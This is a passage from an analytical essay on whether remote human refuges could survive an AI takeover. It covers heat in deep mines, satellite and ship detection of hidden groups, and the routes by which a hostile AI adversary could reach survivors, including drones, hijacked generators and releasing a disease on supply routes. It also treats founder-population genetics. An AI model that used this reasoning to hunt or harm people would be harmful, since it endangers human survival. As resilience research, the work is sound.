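Rock gets hotter with depth, by about 25°C per km according to Turchin and Green. They conclude that bunkers below 1 km would be extremely difficult to build, because the surrounding rock could be 40°C or more. The temperature at a depth of d kilometres is roughly

T = T₀ + 25 × d

where T₀ is the average temperature of the ground near the surface.

| Depth | Arctic mine (T₀ = −5°C) | Temperate mine (T₀ = 10°C) | Desert mine (T₀ = 20°C) |
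|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | −2.5°C | 12.5°C | 22.5°C |
| 500 m | 7.5°C | 22.5°C | 32.5°C |
| 1 km | 20°C | 35°C | 45°C |
| 2 km | 45°C | 60°C | 70°C |
| 3 km | 70°C | 85°C | 95°C |

Without cooling or a strong flow of air from the surface, the air in a tunnel gradually approaches the temperature of the rock. In very humid air above about 35°C, sweat no longer cools the body, and even a person at rest overheats within hours. In a temperate climate, the rock reaches that temperature at a depth of 1 km. An Arctic mine would be comfortable at the same depth and hardly need heating.

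The rate at which rock gets hotter with depth varies from place to place. South Africa's Mponeng gold mine is almost 4 km deep, yet its rock is only about 60°C. People can work there because the operator pumps a slurry of ice underground to cool the air. If the refrigeration plant lost power, the deepest tunnels would soon become uninhabitable.

Extra depth also adds little protection from fallout. About 6 cm of rock halves the gamma radiation, so 1 m reduces it to roughly a hundred-thousandth, and 10 m would be more than enough. Turchin and Green mention that particles from a burst of cosmic rays might remain harmful up to 3 km down, but an AI couldn't cause such a burst.

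Thick rock would stop most bombs, but a pursuing adversary could make the tunnels unlivable by destroying the fans, generators and fuel tanks, which are usually on the surface. It could also block the entrances, which are marked on the mine's plans and mostly visible from above.

### Refuge chambers and the San José miners

Many underground mines have refuge chambers, which are sealed rooms or steel boxes where workers can wait for rescue after a fire or collapse. A chamber contains oxygen, water, some food and chemicals that absorb carbon dioxide. American rules for coal mines require enough air for 96 hours, while official guidance in Western Australia recommends at least 36 hours for metal mines. These times are reasonable if a rescue team is coming, but after a loss of control there might not be one.

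The best-known case of long survival underground began on 5 August 2010, when a collapse trapped 33 men about 700 m down in the San José copper and gold mine in Chile. All of them came out alive after 69 days, 17 times as long as the American requirement, but they depended on people at the surface for most of that time.

| Period | Length | Source of food |
|---|---|---|
| Before a drill reached the men | 17 days | Stores in the mine |
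| From first contact to rescue | 52 days | Deliveries through narrow boreholes |

The emergency food at San José was meant to last two or three days. The men made it last more than two weeks by eating a couple of spoonfuls of tuna, a little milk and a biscuit every other day. They drank water stored for the machinery and used vehicle batteries to charge their lamps. By the time the drill reached them, they had lost about 8 kg each on average. San José is evidence that a disciplined group can survive underground for 17 days with almost no food, but not that the group could have lasted 69 days without outside help.

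The men also had far more room than a refuge chamber provides, because about 2 km of tunnel remained open. If the tunnels averaged 20 m² in cross-section, they held 40,000 m³ of air. By the earlier formula, that would have lasted 33 people about 66 days even if no fresh air had leaked in. The heat was harder to escape, and the men endured 32 to 35°C in very humid air. This is consistent with the rock temperature, which should be about 34.5°C at 700 m with an average surface temperature of 17°C.

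### What a mine could give other survivors

A mine has equipment and skills that the other settings mostly lack. Its mechanics rebuild large engines, its welders make and repair steel parts, and its engineers and surveyors know how to dig tunnels and build roads. With explosives and loaders, they could enlarge an underground room or close off a tunnel. If a pump broke, a mine's workshop might be able to make a replacement, whereas a submarine crew would have to rely on finding a spare. The workforce is less suited to founding a population because most of it is male (a later section covers this).

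The largest machines would use a lot of fuel. A haul truck that burns 150 litres an hour uses 1,500 litres in a ten-hour shift, enough to power the camp for four hours. Survivors would have to save such machines for jobs that nothing else could do.

The explosives might be more valuable to farmers than to miners. Mines blast mostly with ammonium nitrate mixed with fuel oil, and ammonium nitrate is also a common fertiliser. It is about 35% nitrogen, so a store of 1,000 tonnes would provide about 350 tonnes of nitrogen, enough for 3,500 hectares of grain at 100 kg per hectare. The closest large area of farmland to Ekati is in northern Alberta, more than 700 km to the south, so the miners would have to haul the fertiliser there in winter, while they still had diesel and food for the journey.

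## How visible stations, islands and mines are

An adversary could look up the locations of most stations, inhabited islands and mines. *Antarctic Facilities Information*, from the Council of Managers of National Antarctic Programs (COMNAP), includes a public map that distinguishes year-round stations from seasonal ones. A downloadable public data file (COMNAP, 2017) lists 115 facilities as open or temporarily closed. COMNAP's *Catalogue of Antarctic Stations* (2017) gives each station's power supply and number of beds. One American station, evidently the one at the South Pole, has 150 beds and 49 people in winter.

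Islands and other remote sites are just as well documented. Governments count islanders in censuses, and Tristan da Cunha publishes its ships' sailing dates. Mining companies file site plans with governments and stock exchanges, and court papers on the Ekati mine indicate how long its fuel will last. A satellite-internet company has its customers' names and knows roughly where their dishes are, because its satellites have to aim a beam at them.

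But these records wouldn't show who was still alive, and some conflict with each other even in normal times. Daily Maverick (2026) found that a Russian survey ship broadcast positions only from St Petersburg between May 2024 and December 2025, which doesn't seem to fit its reported work in Antarctica.

The adversary would therefore have to tell an occupied site from an abandoned one, and machines that run by themselves make this harder. Batzli's *Antarctic Automatic Weather Station Maps* shows the known weather stations in Antarctica that work without people, so a radio signal from the continent doesn't prove that anyone there is alive.

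### What satellites can show

Several kinds of satellite could help the adversary check a site:

| Sensor | Finest detail | How often it covers a place | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best commercial cameras | 30 cm | Up to 15 times a day | Cloud, darkness |
| Sentinel-2 cameras (European) | 10 m | Every 5 days | Cloud, darkness |
| Sentinel-1 radar (European) | About 20 m | About every 6 days with two satellites | Sea ice, rough seas |
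| VIIRS fire detection (American) | 375 m | At least twice a day per satellite | Cloud, small fires |
| VIIRS night lights | 750 m | Every night | Cloud, twilight, covered windows |
| Radio location | Position of the transmitter | Depends on the number of satellites | Radio silence |

The 30 cm images come from Vantor, an American company. In such an image a car is about 15 pixels long, and a person seen from above fills one or two pixels. Vantor says its satellites can photograph 3.5 million km² a day. At that rate, photographing all the land on Earth once would take about six weeks, but photographing 1,000 known remote sites, each covering 25 km², would use less than 1% of one day's capacity. Vantor plans to launch more satellites from 2027, which could photograph the same place as often as every 15 minutes.

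Cloud delays this kind of check but rarely prevents it. If cloud hid an island on 85% of passes, and each pass were independent, the chance of at least one clear picture in 15 passes would be 1 − 0.85¹⁵, or 91%. But cloud can sit over a mountainous island for days, so the adversary might need a few weeks instead of one day.

Darkness is a bigger obstacle near the poles. The sun is below the horizon at the South Pole from late March to late September, and ordinary cameras are almost useless there for most of that time. Most imaging satellites also pass no closer than about 890 km to the Pole. At a height of 600 km, a camera with a resolution of 30 cm straight down would have to look so far sideways that its resolution would worsen to about 1 metre in one direction. The wide-angle VIIRS sensors cover the Pole on every orbit, about 14 times a day, but the whole station fills only a pixel or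 two of their images.

Satellite radar works in darkness and through cloud because it sends out its own radio pulses and records the echoes. Some commercial radar satellites can pick out details of about 25 cm over a small area. Comparing two radar images of the same snow can sometimes reveal vehicle tracks too faint for a camera, though wind and fresh snow also change the echoes.

A station's heat is hard to detect in coarse thermal images. Suppose a station has 2,000 m² of roof that is 5°C warmer than the snow around it. In an image with 100 m pixels, like those from the American Landsat satellites, the roof would make one pixel 1°C warmer. In an image with 375 m pixels, the difference would be only 0.07°C, and natural variation in the snow's temperature would hide it. In 2023 the British company SatVu took thermal images with 3.5 m pixels before its satellite's camera failed. The roof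 would cover about 160 of those pixels and be obvious.

Radio transmissions can reveal a site in any weather. According to Sensors and Systems' *New Satellites Launching to Enhance Maritime Visibility* (2025), the French company Unseenlabs had 17 satellites that locate ships by the signals from their electronics, with two more about to launch. Windward's *Radio Frequency (RF) Detection* explains that the frequency, power and timing of a signal can also show what kind of equipment is sending it. Unseenlabs' satellites could presumably locate a radar or a radio on land too.

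### The South Pole in winter

The South Pole crew already hides most of its lights in winter. It covers the windows and uses dim red lamps outdoors because other light would spoil observations of the aurora. It could also stop using its satellite links and still listen to broadcasts, but it would then have no advice from doctors elsewhere and no way to contact other survivors.

The station's heat is harder to hide. Burning 450,000 gallons of diesel a year releases an average of about 2,000 kilowatts of heat, nearly all of which ends up outdoors. If the crew moved into the Lifeboat and used 110,000 gallons a year, the average would fall to about 500 kilowatts. Moving there early would save fuel and make the station less visible. But if the crew turned the heat off completely in midwinter, pipes would start to freeze within hours.

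In extreme cold, generator exhaust also freezes into a plume of ice fog. Cameras couldn't photograph the plume in the dark, but after sunrise in September they could record it, along with any recent tracks and the doorways dug out of the snow. To limit their tracks, the crew could walk instead of driving tractors, unless they had to move heavy fuel drums.

### Potato fields on Tristan da Cunha

People on Tristan could do without heating because the winters are mild. They could also cover their windows, and they would lose most of their electric light anyway when the diesel ran out. A kitchen fire is far too small for VIIRS to detect, but a high-resolution camera might pick up the smoke on a clear day.

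The fields would be the clearest sign that people were still there. The islanders would need about 11 hectares of potatoes, which would cover about 1,100 pixels even in a free Sentinel-2 image. The fields would be bare after planting, green in summer and bare again after the harvest, whereas abandoned fields would soon turn to grass. If the islanders left the fields unplanted for a year, they would lose half their food and the next year's seed potatoes, which wouldn't keep. They could plant many small plots in odd places instead, but this would take more work, and a program that compared images from different months might still detect the plots.

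Cattle are weaker evidence, because they could live on the island without people. Boats are stronger evidence, but the islanders could keep them under cover and fish at night. This would reduce the catch and make a dangerous job more dangerous.

### Ekati under snow

Nobody could hide the pits and piles of waste rock at Ekati, which will remain visible for centuries, but survivors could try to make the mine look abandoned. In winter, a ploughed road or runway is a dark strip across white ground, which would show that someone had driven there since the last snowfall. If no aircraft were coming, the survivors would lose very little by leaving the runway and most of the roads unploughed, though they would still need a path to the fuel tanks.

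Lights at Ekati would be more noticeable than at a mine farther south, because it gets only about four hours of daylight in midwinter. The crew could cover the windows and switch off the outdoor lamps. But as at the South Pole, they couldn't stop heating the camp for long, and its generators would give off exhaust and heat all winter.

A journey out would be particularly risky for those who stayed behind, because anyone driving to Yellowknife would leave a 300 km track leading back to the camp.

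| Sign of life | How long people could stop it | What it would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Radio and satellite internet | Indefinitely | Medical advice and contact with other survivors |
| Lights | Indefinitely | More accidents outdoors |
| Vehicle tracks and cleared snow | Weeks or a whole winter | Blocked doors, and fuel and food to carry by hand |
| Boats | Days, or during daylight only | Less fish and more danger at sea |
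| Heat and exhaust | Hours in a polar winter, indefinitely on Tristan | Frozen pipes, then deaths from cold |
| Potato fields | Less than one season | Half the islanders' food and next year's seed |

Hiding some of these signs would give only limited protection, because one may be enough to reveal the group. If an adversary had a 20% chance of noticing each of six signs, and the chances were independent, it would notice at least one 74% of the time (1 − 0.8⁶). If the group eliminated three of the signs by giving up its radio, lights and vehicles, the adversary would still notice at least one 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³).

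### Villages without radio or engines

Uncontacted peoples have no electric lights, radios or engines, but many of them clear forest for gardens. Kesler and Walker (2015), in *Geographic Distribution of Isolated Indigenous Societies in Amazonia*, located 28 isolated communities from these clearings. Even for these communities, they could narrow the search with existing records, namely the Brazilian government's approximate locations and news reports of flights over the forest. They then confirmed the gardens and thatched roofs in satellite images with 50 cm resolution. Walker, Hamilton and Groth (2014), in *Remote sensing and conservation of isolated indigenous villages in Amazonia*, measured the gardens and houses of five such villages near the border between Brazil and Peru.

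In *Machine learning with remote sensing data to locate uncontacted indigenous villages*, Walker and Hamilton (2019) automated part of the search. They trained a program of 1,000 decision trees on 25 uncontacted and 500 contacted villages, using the size of each clearing, its elevation, its distance from lights and towns, and several other features. The program labelled a village uncontacted if at least a fifth of the trees did. In tests on villages left out of the training, it correctly identified all 25 uncontacted villages and 98% of the contacted ones.

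Finding unknown villages was harder, because landslides and fallen trees also leave clearings. Walker and Hamilton searched within 100 km of the known groups and found 20 possible sites. They could get high-resolution images of eight. Five were natural clearings and three were villages, only one of which seemed to be inhabited. The sample is tiny, but it shows that a village found in satellite images may be empty.

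Fires can help reveal where a hidden group lives. One isolated Yanomami group in Brazil left its village in late 2014, and for a year and a half nobody outside knew where it was. Satellite fire alerts then led Walker and Hamilton to its new village, where a high-resolution image showed large gardens. The group had moved only 13 km, according to *Remote sensing evidence for population growth of isolated indigenous societies in Amazonia* (Walker, Flinn and colleagues, 2023).

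The same 2023 study attributes 116 fire detections and 460 hectares of clearings to a larger people of perhaps 500 to 1,000. But a village of probably fewer than 50 people had left no trace in five years of forest and fire data. They might have died, moved or stopped clearing enough forest to show up in the data. Walker and colleagues consider the Mashco Piro, nomadic hunter-gatherers, "nearly impossible to track with satellite imagery".

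Villagers who garden differ from the people of Tristan mainly in how much land they clear. Nomads differ more, because they leave nothing in one place long enough to show up in a comparison of satellite images. But a low-flying drone with a thermal camera might detect their fires or bodies through gaps in the trees. The people of North Sentinel have less forest to move through, since their island is only about 60 km².

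### Ships that do not report their position

Survivors might also be visible when they travel or fish. Large ships broadcast their identity and position through the automatic identification system (AIS), mainly to avoid collisions, but a crew can turn it off or send a false position.

Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024), in *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, looked for ships missing from public AIS records. They analysed 2 million gigabytes of satellite images from 2017 to 2021, covering more than 15% of the ocean. A steel ship reflects radar much more strongly than the sea around it, so their program flagged a pixel as a possible ship if

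x > μ + nσ

where x is the pixel's brightness, μ is the average brightness of the surrounding sea and σ is its standard deviation. They set n between 14 and 24, depending on the satellite and the date. A neural network then rejected false detections and estimated each ship's length. Finally, they compared the ships with 53 billion AIS positions to find out which had been broadcasting.

The study detected an average of about 63,300 vessels at any moment. Between 72% and 76% of the industrial fishing vessels were missing from public tracking, as were 21% to 30% of other vessels. Its method found more than 95% of ships over 50 m long and about 80% of those between 25 and 50 m, but missed most vessels under 15 m.

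Tristan's small fishing boats would therefore usually escape it. Paolo and colleagues also excluded the first kilometre from shore, where rocks can be mistaken for boats, and had no suitable radar images of Antarctic waters. False alarms would also hamper a search for a single boat. The study's upper estimate is 5.4 false detections per 10,000 km², or up to 17 within 100 km of Tristan per satellite pass.

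Newer systems are better at finding small boats. Global Fishing Watch's *An AI Breakthrough in Ocean Monitoring* reports that a program using Sentinel-2 images with 10 m resolution detects about three times as many vessels as the radar study did, including some less than 10 m long. It can detect wood and fibreglass boats as well as metal ones. The program works only in daylight and clear weather, so it would miss boats that fish at night.

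The data also arrive quickly. *Satellite Imagery and AI* (2023) describes four detection programs that process 1.9 terabytes of images a day in near real time. Anyone can download the radar detections, from as recently as five days ago, from Global Fishing Watch's *Vessel Detections Dataset from Sentinel-1 SAR*.

*SAR Vessel Detection and Gross Tonnage Estimation from Heterogeneous Datasets* (2026) adds estimates of each ship's type and internal volume. These estimates help show whether the ship should be broadcasting, since the rules exempt many smaller vessels. They would be less useful after a collapse, when most surviving boats would probably not be broadcasting.

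A boat would also have less traffic to hide in. *Global patterns and drivers of untracked industrial fishing* (Seguin, Le Manach and colleagues, 2025) reports industrial fishing in 47% of the world's coastal marine protected areas between 2022 and 2024, with no match in public tracking for 67% of the vessel detections. *Little-to-no industrial fishing occurs in fully and highly protected marine areas* (Raynor, Orofino and colleagues, 2025) found an average of one fishing vessel per 20,000 km² when a satellite passed over the most strictly protected areas. These findings are compatible because an area where one ship fishes occasionally counts as fished, even if it is empty most of the time. If fishing stopped worldwide, much of the ocean might be as empty as those strictly protected areas, and an adversary would have time to examine every boat it detected.

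### How an adversary could get there

A long-range ballistic missile could reach any of these stations, islands or mines in under an hour, in any season. An adversary that had no missiles to spare, or wanted to capture people alive, would have to send aircraft, ships or robots.

A drone flying the 2,800 km from Cape Town to Tristan would usually face a headwind. If a drone has an airspeed v and can stay up for E hours, and a wind of speed w blows against it on the way out and behind it on the way back, the farthest it can go and still return is

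r = E × (v² − w²) / (2v)

With an airspeed of 200 km/h and 30 hours of fuel, the drone could fly out 3,000 km and return in still air. An 80 km/h wind along the route would cut that to 2,520 km, too short for a round trip to Tristan. But an attack drone doesn't have to come back, and on a one-way flight against the same wind it could cover 3,600 km. The small battery-powered drones common in recent wars would need a ship to carry them most of the way.

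Antarctica is hardest to enter between about April and September. The sea ice grows to roughly six times its summer area, storms are frequent, and at the South Pole fuel and hydraulic fluid can thicken in the cold. Yet in June 2016 a small propeller aircraft flew about 2,400 km from the British station Rothera to the Pole and evacuated two people. An adversary with suitable aircraft could make the same flight, though it might have to wait for better weather. By summer it could use the normal air and sea routes.

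Most vehicles could reach Ekati only over the winter ice, but an aircraft or drone from Yellowknife could arrive within an hour or two in any season.

Distance gives no protection if the adversary can control equipment already on the site. A generator connected to the internet might shut down on a false command, and in midwinter that could be as dangerous as an armed drone. A crew with mechanics could disconnect it from the network and run it by hand if they recognised the problem in time.

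### Infection on the supply route

An adversary could also harm a remote group without finding it or sending anything there. It could release a disease in the cities from which people travel, and wait for normal traffic to carry it. If a share p of travellers have the disease without knowing it, the chance that at least one person in a group of n brings it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of travellers are infected, the risk depends heavily on how many people arrive:

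| Arrival | People | Chance that someone is infected |
|---|---|---|
| South Pole in midwinter | 0 | 0% |
| One ship to Tristan | 12 | 11% |
| One summer flight to McMurdo | 100 | 63% |
| One shift change at a large mine | 200 | 87% |

With ten ships a year, the chance for Tristan would rise to 70%. The week at sea would help, because passengers might become ill before they landed, but if the disease had a longer incubation period, they would land before showing symptoms.

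This method works only while the traffic continues, so an adversary would have to release the disease before doing anything that stopped the ships and aircraft.

### Without satellites

An adversary might lose its satellites in a war, or be unable to replace them because nobody was left to build and launch rockets. If satellites fail at random after an average of seven years, about half would still work after five years and a quarter after ten. Vantor's 15 passes a day would fall to about seven and then four, which would still be more than enough to check known locations. Losing the ground stations would have a more sudden effect, because the adversary couldn't direct the cameras or collect the images without them.

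The AI would still have the old maps, photographs and station lists, and only its knowledge of who was alive would go out of date. It would then have to send a ship or an aircraft to check on Kerguelen, as the Allies did in the Second World War.

Drones would also be harder to control, because they use satellites for navigation and long-distance communication. If a drone without satellite navigation drifted off course by 2 km an hour, it would be 28 km off after a 14-hour flight to Tristan. At that distance the drone might miss a boat, but its radar could still pick up the island's 2,000-metre mountain.

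## Whether the survivors could found a lasting population

A remote group could have plenty of food, stay hidden from an adversary for decades, and still die out when its last members grew old. To last, it needs enough births to replace deaths, enough genetic variety to limit inbreeding, and enough people to keep essential skills alive. A group large enough to avoid inbreeding can easily be far too small to run a steelworks, yet writers on refuges tend to cover all three needs with one number. Hanson assumed 100 survivors living close together, and Turchin and Green give 100 to 1,000 in their paper on islands.

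### Effective population size

Small groups lose genetic variety by chance. Some people have no children, and those who do pass on only half their genes to each child, so some variants disappear in every generation. The speed of the loss depends on the effective population size (Ne), which is the size of an idealised population that would lose variety as fast as the real one does. If the only complication is an uneven number of men and women,

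Ne = 4 × men × women / (men + women)

where both numbers include only people who could still have children. A submarine crew of 140 men and 15 women has an Ne of about 54, while an evenly split crew of 155 has an Ne of about 155. The 15 women have such a large effect because half of the next generation's genes come from them, however many men there are.

Even 54 may be too high, because the formula assumes that each of the 140 men is equally likely to father any child. If the women formed lasting couples with 15 of the men, the other 125 would have no children, and Ne would be 30.

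If Ne stays constant, the share of variety left after t generations is

(1 − 1/(2Ne))ᵗ

A group with an effective population size (Ne) of 50 loses 1% of its genetic diversity per generation. After six or seven generations, the average child is as inbred as the child of first cousins. Turchin and Green cite research that first cousins' children have 1.3 to 1.6 times the usual 3% rate of birth defects, or roughly 4 to 5%. That increase would cause suffering, but it wouldn't end a population.

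### The dispute over 50 and 500

In 1980 the geneticist Ian Franklin proposed the 50/500 rule, under which a population needs an effective population size (Ne) of at least 50 to avoid serious inbreeding in the short term, and at least 500 to stay able to adapt in the long term. The first number came from animal breeders, who had found that livestock could tolerate losing about 1% of their genetic variety per generation. The second was an estimate of the size at which new mutations add genetic variety as fast as chance removes it.

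Turchin and Green describe 50 and 500 as minimum numbers of organisms, though they add that only fertile individuals count. But even the number of fertile people overstates the effective population size (Ne) when some have many more children than others. Frankham, Bradshaw and Brook (2014), whom they cite for the rule, argued for doubling both numbers, to 100 and 1,000. Franklin and two colleagues replied that the original rule was still valid.

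Much of the evidence in this dispute comes from other animals, which, unlike people, can't treat illness or use family records to avoid inbreeding. Neither 50 nor 500 is a threshold below which a population suddenly fails, and a group that grows quickly can start below 50 without losing much genetic variety. Suppose the submarine's 15 women have five children each, and so do all their female descendants. The next four generations would number about 75, 190, 470 and 1,170, and the group would lose only about 2% of its genetic variety in the first five generations. A population that stayed at an Ne of 50 would lose about 5% over the same period.

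### The 70 founders of New Zealand and the Americas

Hanson also argues from history, as do Turchin and Green. All three say that groups of about 70 people colonised both Polynesia and the New World, and they cite a genetic study for each. Neither study gives 70 as the total number of settlers.

The first, by Murray-McIntosh and colleagues (1998), covered only New Zealand, not the whole of Polynesia. It used mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit only from their mothers, so its estimate of about 70 founders counts only women. With as many men, there would have been about 140 adults, plus any children. *Reconstructing colonization dynamics to establish how human activities transformed island biodiversity* (2024) simulated the settlement of New Zealand using archaeological and climate records, and found that it required about 500 founders, who arrived between 1233 and 1257. *Genetic characterization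 of populations in the Marquesas Archipelago* cites evidence of a planned mass migration in the early 1300s, including rapid spread along the coast and varied mitochondrial DNA among the first settlers. The dates in these two papers differ by half a century or more, but both accounts are inconsistent with settlement by a few canoes of castaways.

The second study, *On the Number of New World Founders* (Hey 2005), compared nine stretches of DNA from Asian and Native American people and fitted a model in which one population splits into two. In the best fit, the ancestral Asian population had an effective size of about 9,000, and 0.8% of it founded the American population, which gives 72. This is an effective size, so the number of migrants was probably larger. It also covers only speakers of Amerind languages, not the Inuit and several other peoples. The model's best date for the split was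 about 7,000 years ago, half the age of the oldest generally accepted archaeological site, so its other results may not be very precise either.

Later estimates vary enormously:

| Study | Effective number of founders of the Americas |
|---|---|
| Hey | About 70 |
| Kitchen and colleagues | 1,000 to 5,400 |
| Fagundes and colleagues | 230 to 300, but possibly 100 to 3,700 |

*A Three-Stage Colonization Model for the Peopling of the Americas* (Kitchen, Miyamoto and Mulligan, 2008) reached its upper figure by doubling an estimate of 2,700 women. In *How strong was the bottleneck associated to the peopling of the Americas?*, Fagundes, Tagliani-Ribeiro and colleagues (2018) suggest that Hey's figure was too low because his model allowed unrealistically high migration after the split. Later arrivals would have added genetic variety, so fewer founders could account for the variety in living people.

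All these founding groups succeeded, but others of the same size may have died out and left no descendants for geneticists to study. The successful groups had also chosen to settle, and presumably brought women, tools and people who knew how to live off the land.

### Fifteen women and seventy-five children

For a submarine crew, births are a harder limit than genes. To keep the number of women steady, each woman needs an average of

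1 / (0.49 × s)

children, where 0.49 is the share of babies who are girls and s is the share of girls who live to have families of their own. With modern medicine this is about 2.1 children. If 30% of girls died young, it would be 2.9, and if half did, 4.1.

A population founded by a crew with 15 women would shrink at first. If each woman had five children, the second generation would number 75, less than half the crew. Each woman would need to have more than ten children to match the crew's size.

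| Women in a crew of 155 | Ne | Second generation with five children each | Children per woman for a second generation of 155 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19 | 25 | 31 |
| 15 | 54 | 75 | 10.3 |
| 40 | 119 | 200 | 3.9 |
| 78 | 155 | 390 | 2.0 |

Seventy-five people could still found a large population. But they would have to do all the heavy work once the crew grew old, and a single accident at sea could kill a large share of them.

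Bad luck also matters more when there are few women. If the number of daughters who survive to adulthood varies at random around an average of 2 per woman, the chance that one woman's female line eventually dies out is about 20%. For five women, the chance that all their lines die out is 0.2⁵, or 0.03%. If the average is only 1.2, each line has a 69% chance of dying out, and the chance that all five do is about 15%. With fifteen women, the chance of losing every line falls to 0.4%. These figures leave out storms, epidemics and other events that could kill many people at once.

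These women did not agree to have five children when they joined a navy, and some would refuse. Forcing them would be an atrocity and would probably split the group. If 1% of births killed the mother, as may happen without surgery or transfusions, a woman who had five children would have about a 5% chance of dying in childbirth.

Delaying having children would make a lasting population less likely. Turchin and Green suggest that a crew could spend up to ten years under water and have children afterwards, using in vitro fertilisation if necessary, but few refuges would have the equipment or a specialist to perform it. Without it, a woman of 32 who waited ten years would probably have no children.

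### Women in each setting

Turchin and Green reported that the American navy had selected 50 women to serve on Ohio-class boats in 2016. Because each boat has two crews, they expected only a few on each. They concluded that existing crews could not found a sustainable population, but later in the paper argued that one crew of 155 could be enough to rebuild civilisation. Both claims can be true only if the navy first recruits many more women.

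Women have since become more common on American submarines, and a mixed crew on a missile boat might now include 10 to 30 women. Britain and France also allow women on their submarines, but there is no public sign that Russia or China does. Most submariners are in their twenties or thirties, a better age range for founding a population than in any other setting except a large island.

Polar crews are older, and many of their members are in their forties and fifties. Women make up perhaps a quarter to a third of an American winter crew and about 15% of workers in Canadian mining, where ages run from the late teens to the sixties. Tristan da Cunha and Pitcairn have roughly equal numbers of men and women, but their populations are ageing. The numbers of women below are rough estimates, because few operators publish age and sex together.

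| Setting | People | Women | Women who might have children | Children if each had five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American missile submarine | 155 | 15 | 15 | 75 |
| South Pole in winter | 45 | 13 | 8 | 40 |
| McMurdo in winter | 188 | 55 | 30 | 150 |
| Large mine | 400 | 60 | 40 | 200 |
| Tristan da Cunha | 220 | 110 | 20 | 100 |
| Pitcairn | 40 | 20 | A few | Perhaps 15 |

The mine does surprisingly well because its workforce is large, even though only 15% are women. If 340 men and 40 women could have children, Ne would be 143, far above the submarine's 54. But the mine could feed 400 people for only a few months, and most would want to leave. Tristan already has children, whom the last column leaves out, and it has houses, a school and farmland to raise more. At the South Pole, every child would use up stores that nobody could replace.

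New Zealand and Iceland have so many people that the first two thresholds hardly matter to them, unless almost everyone there dies.

### Two real founder populations

Tristan's settlement began when William Glass, a corporal in a British garrison, stayed behind with his wife and children in 1817. Five women came from St Helena in 1827, and a few sailors and other settlers arrived later. Geneticists trace most of the modern islanders' ancestry to about 15 people, eight men and seven women, for whom the formula gives an Ne of 15.

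About two-thirds of the islanders left in the 1850s, reducing the population to about 33. By the evacuation of 1961 it had grown to about 264, an average of 2% a year, despite the loss of 15 men at sea in 1885.

Some diseases are unusually common among the islanders because they have so few ancestors. Several of the founders seem to have had asthma, which is why so many people on Tristan have it. One probably carried a gene for retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited disease that gradually destroys sight. In the 1960s four of about 240 islanders had it, or one in 60, compared with about one in 4,000 people elsewhere.

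Pitcairn's population grew even faster. It rose from 27 adults in 1790 to 193 people in 1856, an average of 3% a year, despite the killings of the first decade. The Polynesian men left no known children. If six mutineers and ten women had children, Ne was again 15. The anthropologist Harry Shapiro examined the mutineers' descendants in the 1920s and 1930s and found little sign that inbreeding had harmed them.

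Both populations started far below 50 and have lasted two centuries, so the short-term rule is evidently not an absolute minimum for people. But they received some newcomers and never permanently lost contact with the outside world. Two centuries is only about eight generations, which is too short to test the long-term rule.

Pitcairn suggests that a submarine crew might fight over women. The men there did so even though there were nearly as many women as men, and a crew with 15 women would have more than nine men for each woman.

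### How many people it takes to keep a skill

A skill survives only if somebody who has it teaches somebody else. Suppose a group needs 50 skills, from delivering babies to sharpening saws, and each person with one of them has a 20% chance of dying before teaching it to anyone.

| People who have each skill | Chance of losing a given skill in one generation | Chance of keeping all 50 |
|---|---|---|
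| 1 | 20% | Almost zero |
| 2 | 4% | 13% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 67% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 92% |

If a village needed 50 skills and each adult knew four of them, 50 adults would be enough for four people to have each skill. If an industrial economy needed 10,000 skills and each adult had time to master only one, it would take 40,000 adults to have four people for each. These numbers are invented, and nobody has a good estimate of the real ones, but an industrial society clearly needs a population hundreds of times larger than a village's.

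Tasmania may show that a small, isolated population can lose skills over thousands of years. Rising seas cut its people off from Australia about 10,000 years ago, and they probably numbered a few thousand. They later stopped making bone tools and eating fish. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued that the population had too few experts to learn from to maintain complex skills. Critics think the Tasmanians may have had less use for those tools and found better food.

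Hanson thought 100 people could not sustain an industrial society and perhaps not even a farming one. Their machines would soon break down, and most of their books would describe things they couldn't make. He therefore suggested filling refuges with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, with their tools, and periodically bringing in new people from a protected region where others kept up the same way of life. He also proposed isolating groups of people to test whether they could return to a simple, sustainable life.

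Beckstead replied that Hanson was assuming nobody outside the refuge had survived. If a collapse left even one person in 10,000 alive, the survivors would include hunters, farmers and uncontacted peoples, so a refuge would add only a small share of the people with these skills. He acknowledged that a simultaneous food crisis might kill many of these people.

Beckstead's reply is convincing about hunting and gardening but less so about technical knowledge. He mentions the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who argued that modern industry grew out of particular European habits of science and craft and might never have arisen without them. If Mokyr is right, the descendants of uncontacted peoples might never build an engine. After a loss of control, a group that could read, do calculations and repair a pump might therefore be harder to replace than one that could hunt. Submarines, polar stations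 and mines all have people with these technical skills, but hardly any of them have lived off the land.

### From 155 people to a million

Turchin and Green estimate that, in the best case, a landed submarine crew would have several thousand descendants after 100 years and a million after nearly 300. They add that most of the crew's equipment would be lost within the first century, and that a few thousand people could maintain only a primitive society.

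Going from 155 to a million in 300 years takes growth of

(1,000,000 / 155)^(1/300) − 1 ≈ 3% a year

Growth of 3% a year is possible for a while, since Pitcairn's population grew about that fast. The French Canadian population grew roughly 2.5% a year for a century after the 1760s. Sustaining 3% for three centuries would be much harder. With 27 years between generations, women would need to average about 4.5 children who survived to adulthood. If a quarter of children died young, that would mean an average of six births per woman for 11 generations.

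The calculation also counts all 155 people towards growth. Starting from 15 couples is more realistic for a crew with 15 women.

| Growth per year | Time to double | From 155 people to a million | From 30 people to a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 300 years | 350 years |
| 2% | 35 years | 440 years | 530 years |
| 1% | 70 years | 880 years | 1,050 years |
| 0.07% | 1,000 years | 12,700 years | 15,000 years |

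The last row uses Hanson's figure for early farmers, whose numbers doubled about every thousand years. He concluded from this kind of growth that 100 survivors could return humanity to its present population and productivity within 20,000 years. Jason Matheny also expected 100 people to take thousands of years to repopulate the Earth, which he called a small setback compared with extinction.

Hanson's result differs from Turchin and Green's mainly because they assume different death rates. Early farmers also had many children, but famine, disease and violence prevented most of the population growth. Survivors who understood germs and had empty farmland might do much better. If their population grew by 3% a year for the first century and 1% a year after that, 155 people would become a million in about 690 years.

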